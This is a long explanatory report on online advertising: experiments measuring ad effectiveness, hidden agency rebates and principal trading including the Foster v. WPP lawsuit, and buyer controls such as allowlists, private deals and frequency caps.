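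The average combined two kinds of customer. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, found that the ads brought purchases from new and infrequent customers. But frequent customers accounted for most of the cost, and the ads did not change what they bought. They are like the people with full baskets in the table above.

eBay was already famous and ranked well in free results. A little-known shoe shop might lose many more sales by switching off its search ads, especially if rivals bid for its name. The experiment also measured short-term sales only.

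### Social ads: Facebook's records against its experiments

Advertisers often can't run an experiment, so analysts try to correct for the differences between people who saw an ad and people who didn't. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, tested how well this works using 663 randomised experiments that American advertisers had run on Facebook between November 2019 and March 2020. The median experiment included 7.3 million people. They ignored the control groups and tried to estimate the same effects from the test groups alone.

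The researchers used two methods. Propensity score matching compares each person who saw the ad with people who were about equally likely to see it but didn't. Double machine learning predicts who sees the ad and who buys, then checks whether the errors in the two predictions are related. Facebook gave the researchers more than 5,000 facts about each user, including its own estimates of how likely the person was to buy.

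| Outcome | Median lift in the experiments | Double machine learning | Propensity score matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

For purchases, the better method gave a median lift nearly five times too high. Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the methods. Facebook runs a separate auction for each impression to decide who sees an ad, using information it doesn't keep, so an analyst can't reconstruct why one user saw the ad and another didn't. An outside measurement company has far less data than Facebook's own researchers.

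Last-click attribution, though crude, was more accurate on Facebook and Instagram. *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2023, revised April 2026) covers 998 of Meta's experiments, which measured 2,226 outcomes. It reports that last-click credit overstated the real effect per dollar by a factor of 1.33 on average. The factor was 1.2 for online shops, 1.5 for other retailers and 2.0 for travel companies, so about half the bookings and other actions credited to travel ads would have happened anyway.

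The result is probably better because people open Instagram to look at photographs, not to shop. If someone clicks on a shoe ad there and buys the shoes that week, the ad may well have caused the sale. On a search engine, the same click often comes from a person who was already looking for shoes, so the researchers warn against applying their figures to search ads. The figures may not apply to smaller advertisers either, because all the advertisers in the sample had chosen to run an experiment, with at least a million people in the test group and 5,000 recorded actions.

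Gordon and colleagues used the experiments to train a model that predicts what an experiment would have found for a campaign that never had one. Its inputs include the campaign's budget, audience and last-click sales. The model explained 88% of the variation between campaigns in extra sales per dollar, compared with 19% for the raw last-click figures. A manager might want to keep only the campaigns that beat the median for their type. For campaigns aimed at purchases and similar final steps, a manager using last-click figures would make a different decision from one using the experiment in about 19% of cases, compared with about 12% for a manager using the model.

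Such a model needs a steady supply of fresh experiments. With 50 of the 2,226 results to learn from, it explained only 37% of the variation. A version that learned from the campaigns of late 2019 and predicted those of early 2020 explained 60%, compared with 81% for one that learned from 2020 campaigns. Amazon already uses a version of the method for its advertisers, and Meta uses a similar one that it developed separately. (Moakler works for Meta, and his two co-authors hold posts at Amazon as well as their university.)

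*Attributed, But Not Incremental* (2026) applies the same approach to a company that advertises to gain new users. The company still uses attribution for daily decisions because experiments are too rare, slow and noisy to replace it, but it corrects the attributed totals with the experiments' results.

### When the two versions reach different people

Advertising platforms offer lift tests, which compare people who may see a campaign with a control group who may not, and A/B tests, which compare two campaigns without a control group. On Meta, an algorithm decides which eligible people see an ad, favouring those most likely to respond. In an A/B test, it may therefore show a running-shoe ad and a formal-shoe ad to quite different kinds of people, even though eligibility for each ad was random. Researchers call this divergent delivery.

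Suppose 4% of regular customers and 1% of other people buy without seeing an ad, and each ad raises both rates by half a percentage point. The algorithm shows ad A to an audience with 60% regular customers, and ad B to an audience with 30%. The purchase rate is 3.3% after ad A and 2.4% after ad B. Ad A looks much better, but the whole difference comes from the audience.

*Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (2025) explains that a lift test does not have this flaw because it compares everybody in the test group, including the people the algorithm passed over, with everybody in a control group drawn from the same population. This makes the algorithm's choices part of the campaign under test. Meta's lift tests are therefore valid for measuring whether a campaign caused sales among the people it could reach, but they don't show whether one picture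 or slogan is more persuasive than another.

Advertisers can compare campaigns with different audiences by running a lift test on each, which Facebook calls a multi-cell test. Liu, Bettaney and Chamberlain, all affiliated with the clothing retailer ASOS, worked out the statistics for these tests in *Designing Experiments to Measure Incrementality on Facebook* (2018). The difference between two lifts contains the random error of four groups instead of two, so detecting a difference as large as a single campaign's effect takes about four times as many people in total as detecting that effect alone. If one campaign is only slightly better than the other, the test needs far more people.

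An advertiser also has to trust the platform to run the test correctly, since the platform assigns the groups and records who saw the ads. A regional test can partly check the platform's results, because the advertiser can choose the regions and count the sales itself.

### Display ads on other companies' websites

Johnson and colleagues analysed 432 banner ad experiments that 431 advertisers ran between June and September 2015 on the Google Display Network, through which Google places ads on two million websites. The average experiment included four million users and lasted 20 days. Google showed the ads to 70% of the people in each experiment and withheld them from the rest.

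The median campaign raised visits to the advertiser's site by 17% and conversions by 8%. Advertisers counted sign-ups and searches for the nearest shop as conversions, as well as purchases. In the middle 80% of experiments, the change in conversions ranged from a fall of 9% to a rise of 83%.

Advertisers who can't track purchases often use visits as a substitute, which makes ads look more effective than they are. People who came to a site because of an ad were less likely to buy than its usual visitors, and at the median a 10% rise in visits came with a rise of only about 5% in conversions. Ads can also bring forward a visit that would have happened later. Johnson and colleagues followed 89 campaigns for four weeks after each ended. In 32% of the campaigns, the number of extra visits shrank as the control group caught up, while in 58% it kept growing.

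Google's experiments are the closest match to the shoe company's banner ads, but Google gave the researchers no cost data, so the study can't show whether the campaigns made money. Google also offered the tests only through its sales staff, to advertisers with medium or large budgets, and only for ads placed through its own network. A DSP that buys from dozens of exchanges may get worse ad spaces, and the study doesn't measure how much worse. One of the three authors worked for Google, and another had worked there earlier.

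### Procter & Gamble and Uber

The usual examples of wasted online advertising are two companies that cut their spending sharply, but neither ran a randomised trial. Procter & Gamble, the maker of Pampers and Tide, cut more than $100 million from its digital advertising in the spring of 2017 and reported little effect on its sales. Its cuts for the year came to as much as $200 million. Marc Pritchard, its chief brand officer, said that many ads had been on screen for only a second or two, or had been shown to the same people too often.

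Procter & Gamble moved much of the money it saved into other media and said it reached 10% more people as a result, so sales may have held steady because the new ads worked as well as the old ones. It did not publish a comparison with similar regions or brands where spending stayed the same. People also buy detergent out of habit, and a brand can take longer than a few months to lose customers. Most importantly, the company cut the ads it thought were worst, so the result is weak evidence about the ones it kept.

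According to Kevin Frisch, who had run Uber's performance marketing, the company was spending about $150 million a year on ads to get people to install its app. When it switched off about $100 million of that, he said, the number of new riders hardly changed. Uber now recorded installs it had previously credited to ads as coming from people who had found the app on their own.

Part of the cause was fraud, including false clicks that let ad networks claim credit for installs they didn't cause. Uber's experience therefore doesn't show how much was due to fraud and how much to ads that reached people who would have installed the app anyway. There was no control group, so growth from word of mouth could have hidden a modest drop. Still, if the $100 million had brought in as many riders as the reports claimed, the drop would have been large and hard to miss.

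### How many of the ads work?

Google's experiments allow a rough estimate for display ads. Of the 184 that measured conversions, 53 (29%) found a statistically significant increase. Four found a significant decrease, about as many as chance alone would produce. The other 127 (69%) couldn't distinguish the effect from zero.

Many of those 127 campaigns probably had some effect. If an ad has no effect, chance should make the measured result negative about half the time, but only 26% of all the results were zero or below. Even if all of those came from campaigns with no effect, such campaigns could make up no more than about 52% of the total. The same reasoning gives about 30% for visits. Between a third and a half is a plausible upper limit on the share of these campaigns that had no effect, though some of the rest may have had effects too small to matter.

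The share of campaigns that made a profit is unknown. In Lewis and Rao's typical campaign, sales had to rise by 4% (28 cents on $7) for the ads to break even. The median lifts of 5% for purchases on Facebook and 8% for conversions on Google's network are above that, which suggests many campaigns by large advertisers may pay for themselves. But the break-even point depends on each company's prices, margins and ad costs, which differ widely.

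Most of the experiments took place on Facebook, on search pages or on networks where one company controlled the auction, and the advertisers were large and interested enough to run tests. No comparably large collection of randomised results exists for open auctions, in which a DSP buys from many exchanges at once.

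## Whose interests do media agencies serve when they buy automatically?

The shoe company depends on its agency for most of what it knows about its campaign. The agency picks the sellers and writes the report, and it may earn more from some purchases than from others. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) hires another (the agent) but can't watch everything the agent does. The shoe company can't observe 226 million purchases, so it can't tell whether the agency made them for its client's benefit or its own.

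The advertising trade uses "principal" in a different sense. In principal trading, the agency stops acting as an agent, buys ad space on its own account and resells it to its clients at an undisclosed margin.

### Buying at $2 and selling at $4

Suppose the agency buys 250 million impressions at $2 CPM, for $500,000. It sells them to the shoe company at $4 CPM, for $1 million, and keeps the $500,000 difference. In its plan, the agency compares the $4 price with a benchmark of $5, perhaps what the company paid last year, and reports a 20% saving. At $5, the same $1 million would have bought only 200 million impressions.

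If the agency had bought the space as an agent for 7% of the budget, the share agencies received in ISBA's British audit, it would have kept $70,000 and spent the remaining $930,000 on 465 million impressions at $2 per thousand. The agency earns about seven times as much by reselling, and the shoe company can't see this because it knows the $4 and the $5 but not the $2.

Whether the shoe company has lost anything depends on what the agency bought for $2. If the space is as good as space that normally sells for $5, and the agency got it cheaply by committing its own money early, both sides gain. The agency also risked being left with space it couldn't sell. But if anyone could have bought those impressions for $2, the company paid double, and the $5 benchmark is the price of better space than it received.

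### Payments from sellers

An agency can also profit from a purchase without owning the ad space. In a rebate, the seller returns part of the client's money to the agency. If the agency passes the rebate on, the client gets a discount.

Some rebates grow with the agency's total spending. Suppose an exchange pays an agency 2% of what its clients spend there in a year, but 5% of the whole amount once it reaches $100 million. At $99 million, the agency would receive $1.98 million. Moving another $1 million to the exchange would raise the rebate to $5 million, earning the agency an extra $3.02 million whether or not the ads help the client.

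A seller may pay an agency in free ad space instead of cash, and the agency can then resell that space. Other sellers sign contracts for "consulting" or "research" with fees tied to the agency's spending. Agency groups also own stakes in companies that sell advertising, which gives them a reason to send clients' money there.

### What a signed order used to show

Agencies took hidden payments long before real-time bidding, and have also taken them on print, outdoor and television advertising. A suspicious client could at least compare a signed insertion order with the publisher's invoice and the agency's bill, though this would not have revealed a rebate paid under a separate agreement.

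Each impression in an automated campaign has its own price, so there is no single price to check. Many agency groups run their automated buying through a trading desk, a specialist unit that operates the DSPs for all their clients. If somebody at the desk sets a campaign to prefer the agency's own ad space, the software makes millions of purchases there without anyone having to choose a bad placement by hand.

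In most principal trading of digital ads, the agency also bundles the software, data and media costs into one undisclosed price, according to ANA's *The Continued Acceleration of Principal Media* (2026). Clients can usually check results such as viewability, but not the invoices that show what the agency paid. One technology company that bought programmatic ads this way told the ANA that its purchasing staff could no longer tell whether it was saving money on media. Another received late or incomplete reports of where its ads had run, and sometimes had to spend more elsewhere to get the placement quality it wanted.

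### The K2 study

Advertisers had suspected hidden payments for years. Around 2012, 28% of respondents to an ANA survey said they knew of American media companies paying agencies to steer clients' spending towards them. The ANA later hired K2 Intelligence, a compliance firm, to investigate, and published the results in June 2016.

Between October 2015 and May 2016, K2 asked 281 sources for interviews and spoke to 150 people, including marketers, sellers of ad space and current and former agency staff. It kept their names secret, even from the ANA, and also collected emails and contracts. Of the 117 interviewees who worked directly in American media buying, 59 reported direct experience of undisclosed dealings, according to ANA's *Media Transparency Initiative*. Of those 59, 34 reported rebates and 33 reported problematic principal trading, with some reporting both.

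The rebates ranged from 1.67% to about 20% of spending. Markups in principal trading ranged from about 30% to 90%, so an agency that bought space at a $2 CPM would charge the client $2.60 to $3.80 and keep 23% to 47% of that. (The 100% markup in the earlier example is slightly above K2's range.) Some sources said their employers had pressured media buyers to use the agency's own ad space whether or not it suited the client. K2 also found evidence that senior executives knew about some of the practices and had ordered them.

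K2 called undisclosed dealings "pervasive" in its sample and concluded that they were probably common across the market. The evidence for the first claim is much stronger. About half the sources K2 approached took part, people with a grievance had more reason to talk, and several may have described the same deals, so the figure of 59 out of 117 is not an estimate of how many agencies took hidden payments. Richard Plansky of K2 said the study was "not an investigation or an audit," according to Next TV's *Association of National Advertisers Report Says Agencies Get Rebates*.

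At the ANA's insistence, K2 named no company. The 4A's, the American agencies' trade group, called the report one-sided and said it painted every agency with "the same negative brush" (SHOOTonline's *4A's discredits report as one-sided and fraught with shortcomings*). The 4A's and the agency group Publicis also attacked the report's own lack of transparency (Campaign Brief's *American ANA’s K2 report*). They had a point, because an agency that had passed every rebate on to its clients could not clear itself. But few employees would have described their firm's dealings under their own names, and the emails and contracts are harder to dismiss than the interviews.

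K2 also found that advertisers generally believed their agencies had to act in the client's best interest, even where the contract didn't require it. Some agency executives agreed, but others said they owed clients only what the contract stated. Many contracts let the agency resell ad space to the client once the client opted in.

### How common principal trading is now

The ANA has since surveyed its members twice about principal trading, which it calls "principal media." It received 139 responses in early 2024 and 125 in late 2025.

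| | Early 2024 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Company used principal trading in the past year | 47% | 58% |
| Did not know whether it had | 18% | 12% |
| Expected to use it in the next year | 41% | 56% |
| Bought open-web ads this way | 68% | 43% |
| Unsure that the agency's recommendations served the client | 79% | 90% |
| Had guidelines for its use | 62% | 57% |

Surveys this small can differ by 11 points by chance, so the rise from 47% to 58% is weak evidence by itself. But 37% of respondents in the later survey said their use had increased. The apparent fall in guidelines may not be real, because the 2024 survey did not offer "don't know" as an answer, while 17% chose it in 2025. Of those who gave a different answer in 2025, 69% had guidelines.

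Most companies spent less than 10% of their media budget through principal trading, though 22% spent more than a quarter. The research firm Forrester predicted that it would make up nearly a third of agency billings by the end of 2026. The two figures are compatible if the heaviest users are also the largest advertisers.

The drop in open-web buying matters most for real-time bidding. A media executive at a consumer goods company told the ANA that cheap digital space is sometimes "less costly for a reason" and that quality was more predictable on television. A technology company instead took over its own DSP accounts, which left its agency less opportunity to resell.

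### The case for reselling

Clients helped create the problem. According to the ANA, they pushed agency fees down for years, often at the urging of their purchasing departments, and some took longer to pay. Agencies looked for income that didn't depend on fees.

Principal trading also makes a client's accounts look better. Finance departments often call money spent on ad space "working" and money spent on agency services "non-working." If the shoe company's agency replaces its $70,000 fee with an equal markup, the company records $1 million of working media instead of $930,000, although it is still paying for the same agency staff. The ANA strongly advises against using principal trading mainly to cut agency fees.

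ANA (2024) put the savings at 10–15% for some marketers. A consumer goods company that was temporarily short of money for fees let its agency buy space in advance and keep any profit. The company paid the same CPM as before for space it would have bought anyway. Another advertiser used a marketing mix model, which statistically estimates how much each kind of advertising adds to sales, and found that resold ads did better than its ordinary purchases.

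These accounts come from advertisers who volunteered for interviews, and nobody audited them. They still show that a client can reasonably accept a hidden margin if it knows the margin exists and can compare other prices. A financial services company told the ANA that it worried less about the agency's undisclosed profit than about the agency using principal trading without approval. In the 2025 survey, 13% of respondents said their agency contract didn't mention principal trading, and another 24% didn't know whether it did.

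### Foster v. WPP

The most detailed public allegations about rebates come from a lawsuit by Richard Foster, who ran the entertainment division of GroupM (now WPP Media), the media-buying arm of the agency group WPP. In November 2025 he sued WPP in New York for at least $100 million, claiming that it had fired him for objecting to its handling of rebates.

Foster alleges that GroupM pooled its clients' budgets to reach the spending levels that earned rebates from sellers. According to Digiday's *In fighting a whistleblower suit, WPP put its own account*, the sellers gave GroupM free or discounted ad space, which it relabelled as its own and sold to clients that had agreed to buy such space. Foster estimates that these deals brought in $3–4 billion over five years, and that GroupM should have given clients $1.5–2 billion of it.

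If he is right, clients that never bought the resold space also lost money, because their spending had helped to earn that space. According to Foster's internal report of December 2024, now a court exhibit, GroupM's 30 largest American clients put only 5% of their eligible spending through such deals.

Foster also alleges that GroupM scored each seller by its "extraction rate," the amount of resellable space it gave up relative to what clients spent there. He claims these scores affected the pay of GroupM's investment chiefs around the world. The Media Leader's *Seven things you need to know* also reports his claim that in 2023 an executive proposed moving clients' money away from Meta because Meta had refused such a deal.

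In August 2026 Foster amended his complaint to include the results of an inquiry by Sony, one of WPP's largest clients. Sony had started the inquiry after a criminal case in China, in which a few executives took about $176 million and one received a life sentence, according to *First Amended Complaint Draws Striking Parallel From Foster’s Warnings to Sony’s Findings*, a statement by Foster's lawyers, Brewer, Attorneys & Counselors. Foster says Sony found that in a single year GroupM wrongly kept $350 million of rebates in China and passed on only $110 million. The Media Leader gives the year as 2024, but MediaPost's *WPP Rebate Whistleblower Amends Complaint, Says Sony Probe Backs His Claims* (2026) gives it as 2023. This account of Sony's findings comes from Foster's complaint, so it does not independently confirm his claims.

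WPP calls the complaint baseless. It says Foster's lawyers threatened to go public unless he got a large severance payment, that his 2024 report was a business proposal that mentioned nothing illegal, and that he lost his job in a restructuring that removed his whole division. These arguments mostly concern Foster's motives and the reason for his dismissal, and don't explain what happened to the rebates.

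By early December 2026 the court had dismissed Foster's claim under New York law but let his claims under California law proceed. Sostav's *Суд разрешил продолжить разбирательство по иску бывшего топ-менеджера GroupM к WPP*, a Russian trade report that cites MediaPost, describes the ruling. The court has not decided whether GroupM kept its clients' money, and a trial about retaliation might not settle that question.

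WPP investors have filed a separate class action in federal court in New York, alleging that the company misled them about the strength of its business. According to The Media Leader, Foster's complaint cites interviews in that case in which former WPP executives supported his account.

### Publicis and The Trade Desk

An agency's advice about which software to use can raise the same doubts. In March 2026 Publicis told clients that it no longer recommended The Trade Desk, saying the DSP had failed an independent audit. The Trade Desk's shares fell a further 5% on the news, after falling 7.4% the day before, according to AdNews' *Publicis 'no longer recommends' Trade Desk* (2026).

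The auditor was FirmDecisions, whose parent group had helped to write the recommendations that followed the K2 study. Publicis said The Trade Desk had charged its DSP fee on top of other fees and billed clients for tools it had switched on automatically. The Trade Desk denied failing the audit and said that sharing some of the data Publicis wanted would break confidentiality agreements with customers and partners (Marketing-Interactive's *The Trade Desk denies audit failure as Publicis warns clients against platform*). It also said that reviews by the agency group Omnicom had found no problems, though Omnicom declined to comment (Campaign Asia's *The Trade Desk says Omnicom audits ‘have not identified any issues’*).

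Agency groups had a financial reason to dislike The Trade Desk. Its OpenPath service connects advertisers directly to publishers, bypassing the agencies' trading desks and reducing what they earn from choosing the route to a publisher. Digiday reported that WPP and Dentsu had left OpenPath in February, officially because they couldn't see its fees or placements clearly enough. Publicis's complaint could still be right, since a DSP can overcharge clients and also threaten their agency's income.

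In June Publicis and The Trade Desk announced that they had resolved the differences "identified in the audit," and Publicis began recommending The Trade Desk again (Mediaweek's *Publicis resumes Trade Desk recommendations after audit dispute settled*). To decide whether it had overpaid, a client had to compare the claims of Publicis, which competes with OpenPath, with those of The Trade Desk, which had sent the bills.

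## Which controls do people keep, and what do they achieve?

An advertiser that can't tell whether its agency or its DSP is right about a bill can still limit what either of them may buy. People do this through contracts, lists and settings, each of which covers thousands or millions of impressions. The table starts with the controls furthest from the single purchase. (Some newer automated campaigns don't offer all of them.)

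| Control | What a person decides | When people usually revisit it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract rights to log-level data | Which records suppliers must hand over | When the contract comes up for renewal | Fees of firms that haven't agreed to share |
| Private marketplaces and curated deals | Which sellers to buy from, and on what terms | When somebody renegotiates the deal | Bots on the seller's site; weak sites in a large package |
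| Allowlists and blocklists | Which sites and apps to use or avoid | Irregularly, often after a complaint | Bad pages on approved sites |
| Supply-path optimization | Which exchanges and resellers to buy through | In occasional reviews of fees | Anything about the page or the visitor |
| Frequency caps | How often one person may get the same ad | When planning a campaign | People who use several devices |
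| Audits and refunds | Which past purchases to examine or dispute | After a campaign, or each quarter | Fakes that passed every check |

### Allowlists and JPMorgan Chase

A blocklist names the sites where the DSP may not bid, so a new site can sell to the advertiser until somebody adds it to the list. An allowlist names the only sites where the DSP may bid, so somebody has to approve a new site first. Both depend on the address in the bid request, and a false address gets past either one unless the buyer also checks ads.txt.

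JPMorgan Chase made the best-known switch to an allowlist in March 2017. According to Quartz, The New York Times had told the bank that one of its automated campaigns had placed ads on a site called "Hillary 4 Prison." At the time, the bank's ads were appearing on about 400,000 sites a month.

According to the marketing research service WARC, the bank examined 30 days of records and found that only 12,000 of those sites, or 3%, had led to any activity beyond an impression. An employee then clicked on each address and rejected 7,000, which left 5,000.

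At one minute per site, checking 12,000 sites takes 200 hours, while checking all 400,000 would have taken about 6,700 hours, or more than three years of one person's work. The test for activity made the job manageable, but it worked against small sites. If one impression in a thousand leads to a click, a site that carried 100 of the bank's ads has a 90% chance of recording no clicks, however good it is.

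Kristin Lemkau, JPMorgan Chase's chief marketing officer, reported little change in the cost of impressions or the visibility of the ads, according to Marketing Dive. She also said that the bank's performance measures hadn't deteriorated, but added that it had "only been a few days," according to AdExchanger's *JPMorgan Chase Takes Brand Safety Into Its Own Hands* (2017). This was a before-and-after comparison with no control group, and the bank had pulled its ads from YouTube at about the same time. Neither cost nor visibility shows whether the ads brought in customers.

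The result suggests that a company can stop advertising on almost 99% of its sites without paying more for ads, at least at first. This is probably because the rejected sites had carried few of the ads, as General Motors found in 2018 with the sites it used.

Within six months the bank's list had grown and its ads were on about 10,000 sites, according to Digiday's *JPMorgan Chase has doubled the number of sites it advertises on*. Ken Van Every of DataXu, which ran a buying platform, thought the bank had probably added publishers who asked to be included. He doubted that doubling the list had added much reach, since the most popular sites have far more traffic than the rest. Marc Goldberg, who ran the brand safety firm Trust Metrics, said both kinds of list need regular monitoring and updating.

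Lists can also have gaps from the start. The bank had meant to keep its ads off the finance blog Zero Hedge, but some appeared on the blog's British version, Quartz reported.

An advertiser can gain from revising an old list, though the evidence is thin. Digiday, citing Fiducia, reported that outcomes from Chevrolet's ads rose 30% after General Motors revised the brand's allowlist. The comparison has no control group, and Digiday doesn't say what counted as an outcome.

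Small publishers bear much of the cost of these cuts. A site removed from the list loses the advertiser's money until somebody notices it again, and a small publisher is less likely than a large one to know whom to ask. The ANA's benchmark tracks buyers, so it doesn't measure what the removed sites lost.

### Private and curated deals

In a private marketplace, each bid request carries a number that identifies the deal, and the DSP bids on the agreed terms. These deals usually cost more than open auctions. In the first quarter of 2026, the advertisers in the ANA's benchmark paid an average CPM of $7.77 in private deals and $3.58 in open auctions.

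At those prices, an impression in a private deal must be 2.17 times as likely to meet the buyer's standard as one in the open auction to give the same value for money. If 40% of open-auction impressions meet the standard, about 87% of private ones must. If more than 46% of open-auction impressions meet it, the private deal gives less value even if every impression in it meets the standard.

This calculation probably makes private deals look worse than they are, because the two prices cover different kinds of advertising. In the fourth quarter of 2025, all the connected TV in the benchmark went through private deals (ANA, 2026), and connected TV is expensive. A fair comparison would need prices for the same site sold both ways.

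Private deals don't keep bots out, because the seller chooses who can buy the ad space but not who visits the site. On 29 February 2024, a JPMorgan Chase ad loaded for URLScan's security-scanning bot on a craft website. Adalytics found that The Trade Desk had apparently bought the space through a private deal on Microsoft's exchange. The ad seemed to be aimed at somebody in Houston, but the bot was in an Australian data centre. Adalytics also found that ads bought through private deals had reached the bot on the websites of The Economist and the Los Angeles Times, which most allowlists would accept. These are single cases, and URLScan's bot usually hides that it is a bot, so they don't show how often ads bought through private deals reach bots.

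In a curated deal, a middleman selects space from many publishers, often adds audience data, and sells the package under one deal number. The buyer doesn't have to choose sites but may not know what the selection costs. TripleLift (2026), an SSP, surveyed 223 British and American advertisers and reported that 60% didn't know what they were paying for curation and that 81% named deals that fell short of expectations as a top problem. TripleLift argues that sellers' software should do more of the selecting, so it benefits from the finding that buyers do it badly.

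Buyers trust private marketplaces only a little more than open auctions. IAB's *Business Outcomes Are Just the Beginning* (2026), a survey about video advertising, found that 55% of buyers had "somewhat to no confidence" in the quality of what they bought in private marketplaces, compared with 67% for open auctions. That category seems to include people who were somewhat confident, so these figures may overstate the distrust of both.

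### Supply paths and frequency caps

The newspaper may offer the same impression through several exchanges, and some of those exchanges may resell it to others. In supply-path optimization, someone at the agency or the advertiser compares these routes and stops buying through the worst ones.

In the earlier example, the DSP takes 12% and each exchange takes 20%. If the newspaper won't accept less than $3 CPM, the shoe company has to pay $4.26 through one exchange and $5.33 through two. Dropping the longer route saves 20%. To find this saving, the agency needs to know the fees on both routes, and it may earn a rebate on the more expensive one.

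In the second quarter of 2025, the typical advertiser in the ANA's benchmark cut its SSPs from 19 to 17 and its active sites from 53,799 to 28,958 (ANA, 2025). The private share of spending rose from 64.5% to 87.8%. Yet the TrueCPM Index, the ANA's measure of how much bad impressions add to the price, improved by only 1.3 points. Connected TV's share of spending also jumped that quarter, which probably hid some of the gain.

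A frequency cap limits how many times one person gets the same ad, for example three times a day. The DSP counts by an identifier for the browser or device. If the shoe company uses two DSPs that don't share their counts, a cap of three allows six ads, and a reader with both a phone and a laptop could get twelve. When the identifier works, a cap can prevent many repeats. In the visit to Forbes's slideshow that Adalytics recorded, one visitor got 27 New York Times ads, and a cap of three would have prevented 24 of them.

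### The ANA's better and worse halves

Every quarter, the ANA splits the advertisers in its benchmark in half by TrueAdSpend, the share of their spending that goes to impressions meeting its quality criteria. In the second quarter of 2026, the half with the higher TrueAdSpend paid more per thousand impressions but less per thousand that met the criteria.

| | Q1 2026: better / worse | Q2 2026: better / worse | Q3 2026: better / worse |
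|---|---|---|---|
| TrueAdSpend | 54.0% / 32.1% | 52.3% / 31.1% | 53.2% / 29.6% |
| Average CPM | $5.45 / $7.40 | $7.90 / $6.55 | $9.12 / $6.75 |
| Cost per thousand qualifying impressions | $7.46 / $19.04 | $11.94 / $13.80 | $1.06 apart |
| Sites and apps used | 32,998 / 67,049 | About 19,000 fewer in the better half | 63,420 / 37,653 |

At second-quarter prices, the better half gets about 127 million impressions for $1 million, of which 84 million qualify. The worse half gets 153 million, of which 72 million qualify. So the better half gets about 16% more qualifying impressions. The gap between 52.3% and 31.1% makes the advantage look much larger because those are shares of money, which don't account for the better half's higher average price per impression.

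Digiday reported that adjusting for quality narrowed the price difference between the halves from $2.37 to $1.06 in the third quarter. That wording suggests the better half still paid more after the adjustment, in which case it got fewer good impressions per dollar than the worse half.

The benchmark can't show which controls caused the difference. The ANA sorts the advertisers by the result itself, so the halves would differ even if the results were due entirely to chance. In its first-quarter report, the ANA called a shorter list of sites a "deliberate" choice that improves results, but two quarters later the better half used 68% more sites than the worse half. In the first quarter, the two halves also spent almost the same share of their money in private deals (61.1% and 62.2%).

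The most consistent difference is in measurement. In the first quarter, the worse half spent 21.4% of its money on impressions that the software couldn't measure, compared with 8.1% for the better half. The gap was similar in the second quarter. Some of those ads may have worked well, so part of the gap is in what the advertisers could verify. The better half did slightly worse on invalid traffic and made-for-advertising sites in the first quarter.

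The difference between the two halves could also come from the kinds of media that advertisers buy. Connected TV cost $20.37 per thousand impressions in the third quarter, and 53.6% of the money spent on it met the criteria, compared with 43.1% of all spending. An advertiser that moved money into connected TV would therefore have paid a higher average price and scored better, without controlling its purchases any more carefully.

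The ANA also reports that Kimberly-Clark, which makes Kleenex and Huggies, cut its cost per thousand qualifying impressions by 31.4% and got 45.7% more of them per dollar. These are the same result, since 1 ÷ (1 − 0.314) is about 1.46. The announcement gives no dates and no comparison with other advertisers. Across the whole benchmark, this cost fell by 49%, from $12.77 in the last quarter of 2025 to $6.47 in the first quarter of 2026, so a company's cost could have fallen by 31% in that time without the company changing anything.

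The organisations that publish these results also have an interest in them. Michael Zaneis, who runs TAG, wrote in a comment on MediaPost's *Half Of Advertisers Buying Programmatic Are Underperforming* (2026) that TAG and its partners had created the measures. Fiducia, which sells the log matching, concluded from the third-quarter data that advertisers who measure continuously keep their gains.

Advertisers also choose whether to join the benchmark, and the first to join may have been the most careful. In the third quarter of 2025, when 21 marketers supplied data, half of the advertisers spent more than 50% of their money on qualifying impressions. A year later, when the benchmark included 102 marketers, 29% did. An increase in unmeasurable connected TV advertising probably explains some of the fall.

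### Records, audits and refunds

Log-level data has made it easier to trace where the money goes. When ISBA and PwC repeated their British audit in 2023 with better access to the logs, the share of spending they couldn't explain fell from 15% to 3%, according to Digiday. By the third quarter of 2025, half of the advertisers in the ANA's benchmark had direct contracts with their suppliers (ANA, 2025), and such contracts can include a right to log-level data.

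Advertisers know the fees, but the fees haven't fallen. Among the benchmark's advertisers, they rose from 23.7% of spending at the end of 2025 to 28.5% in the third quarter of 2026, mostly because DSPs charged more. The ANA advises advertisers to ask for an itemised list of these charges, which would at least let them drop services they don't want.

Refunds are worth pursuing only in bulk. In the earlier example, 5,000 bot impressions supported a claim for $22.10. An employee who earns $30 an hour would cost that much in 44 minutes.

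### Rules and samples compared with checking every ad

Rules are cheap because one decision covers many purchases. Checking Chase's 12,000 sites would take 200 hours and cost $6,000 at $30 an hour. At the same wage, spending five seconds on every impression in a $1 million campaign would cost about $9.4 million. But a rule treats everything within its scope alike, so approving a large wiki also approves its worst page. A person who checked each impression would catch that page, but not a well-disguised bot.

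Checking a random sample after the ads have run can fill some of this gap. If 5% of a campaign's placements are bad, a sample of 1,000 will usually put the rate between about 3.6% and 6.4%. The check takes about an hour and a half at five seconds per placement, provided the logs include page addresses. Rare problems need larger samples. If one placement in 10,000 appears beside appalling content, a sample of 1,000 has less than a 10% chance of including one. A sample of 30,000 has a 95% chance, but takes about 42 hours to check.

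People can also use what they find in a sample to write a new rule. TAG (2026) found that 30% of AI slop sites used templates, compared with 1.2% of clean ones. Templates seem useful as a warning sign because AI slop does well on the usual measures of fraud and viewability, but they work better for choosing which sites to review than for blocking sites automatically. If 2% of 10,000 sites are AI slop, blocking every templated site would remove 60 slop sites and 118 clean ones, and leave 140 slop sites in place. A person could review all 178 templated sites in about three hours, at a minute each.

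## What changes when software also picks the audience and the placements?

Allowlists, private deals and frequency caps work only if the buying software accepts limits, and some newer campaign types on the closed platforms accept fewer of them. The advertiser supplies a budget, a goal and material for the ads, and the platform's software chooses the audience, the placements, the bids and often the wording. Google launched its version, Performance Max, in 2021. Meta's first Advantage+ shopping campaigns followed in August 2022, according to PPC Land.

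### What the platform decides

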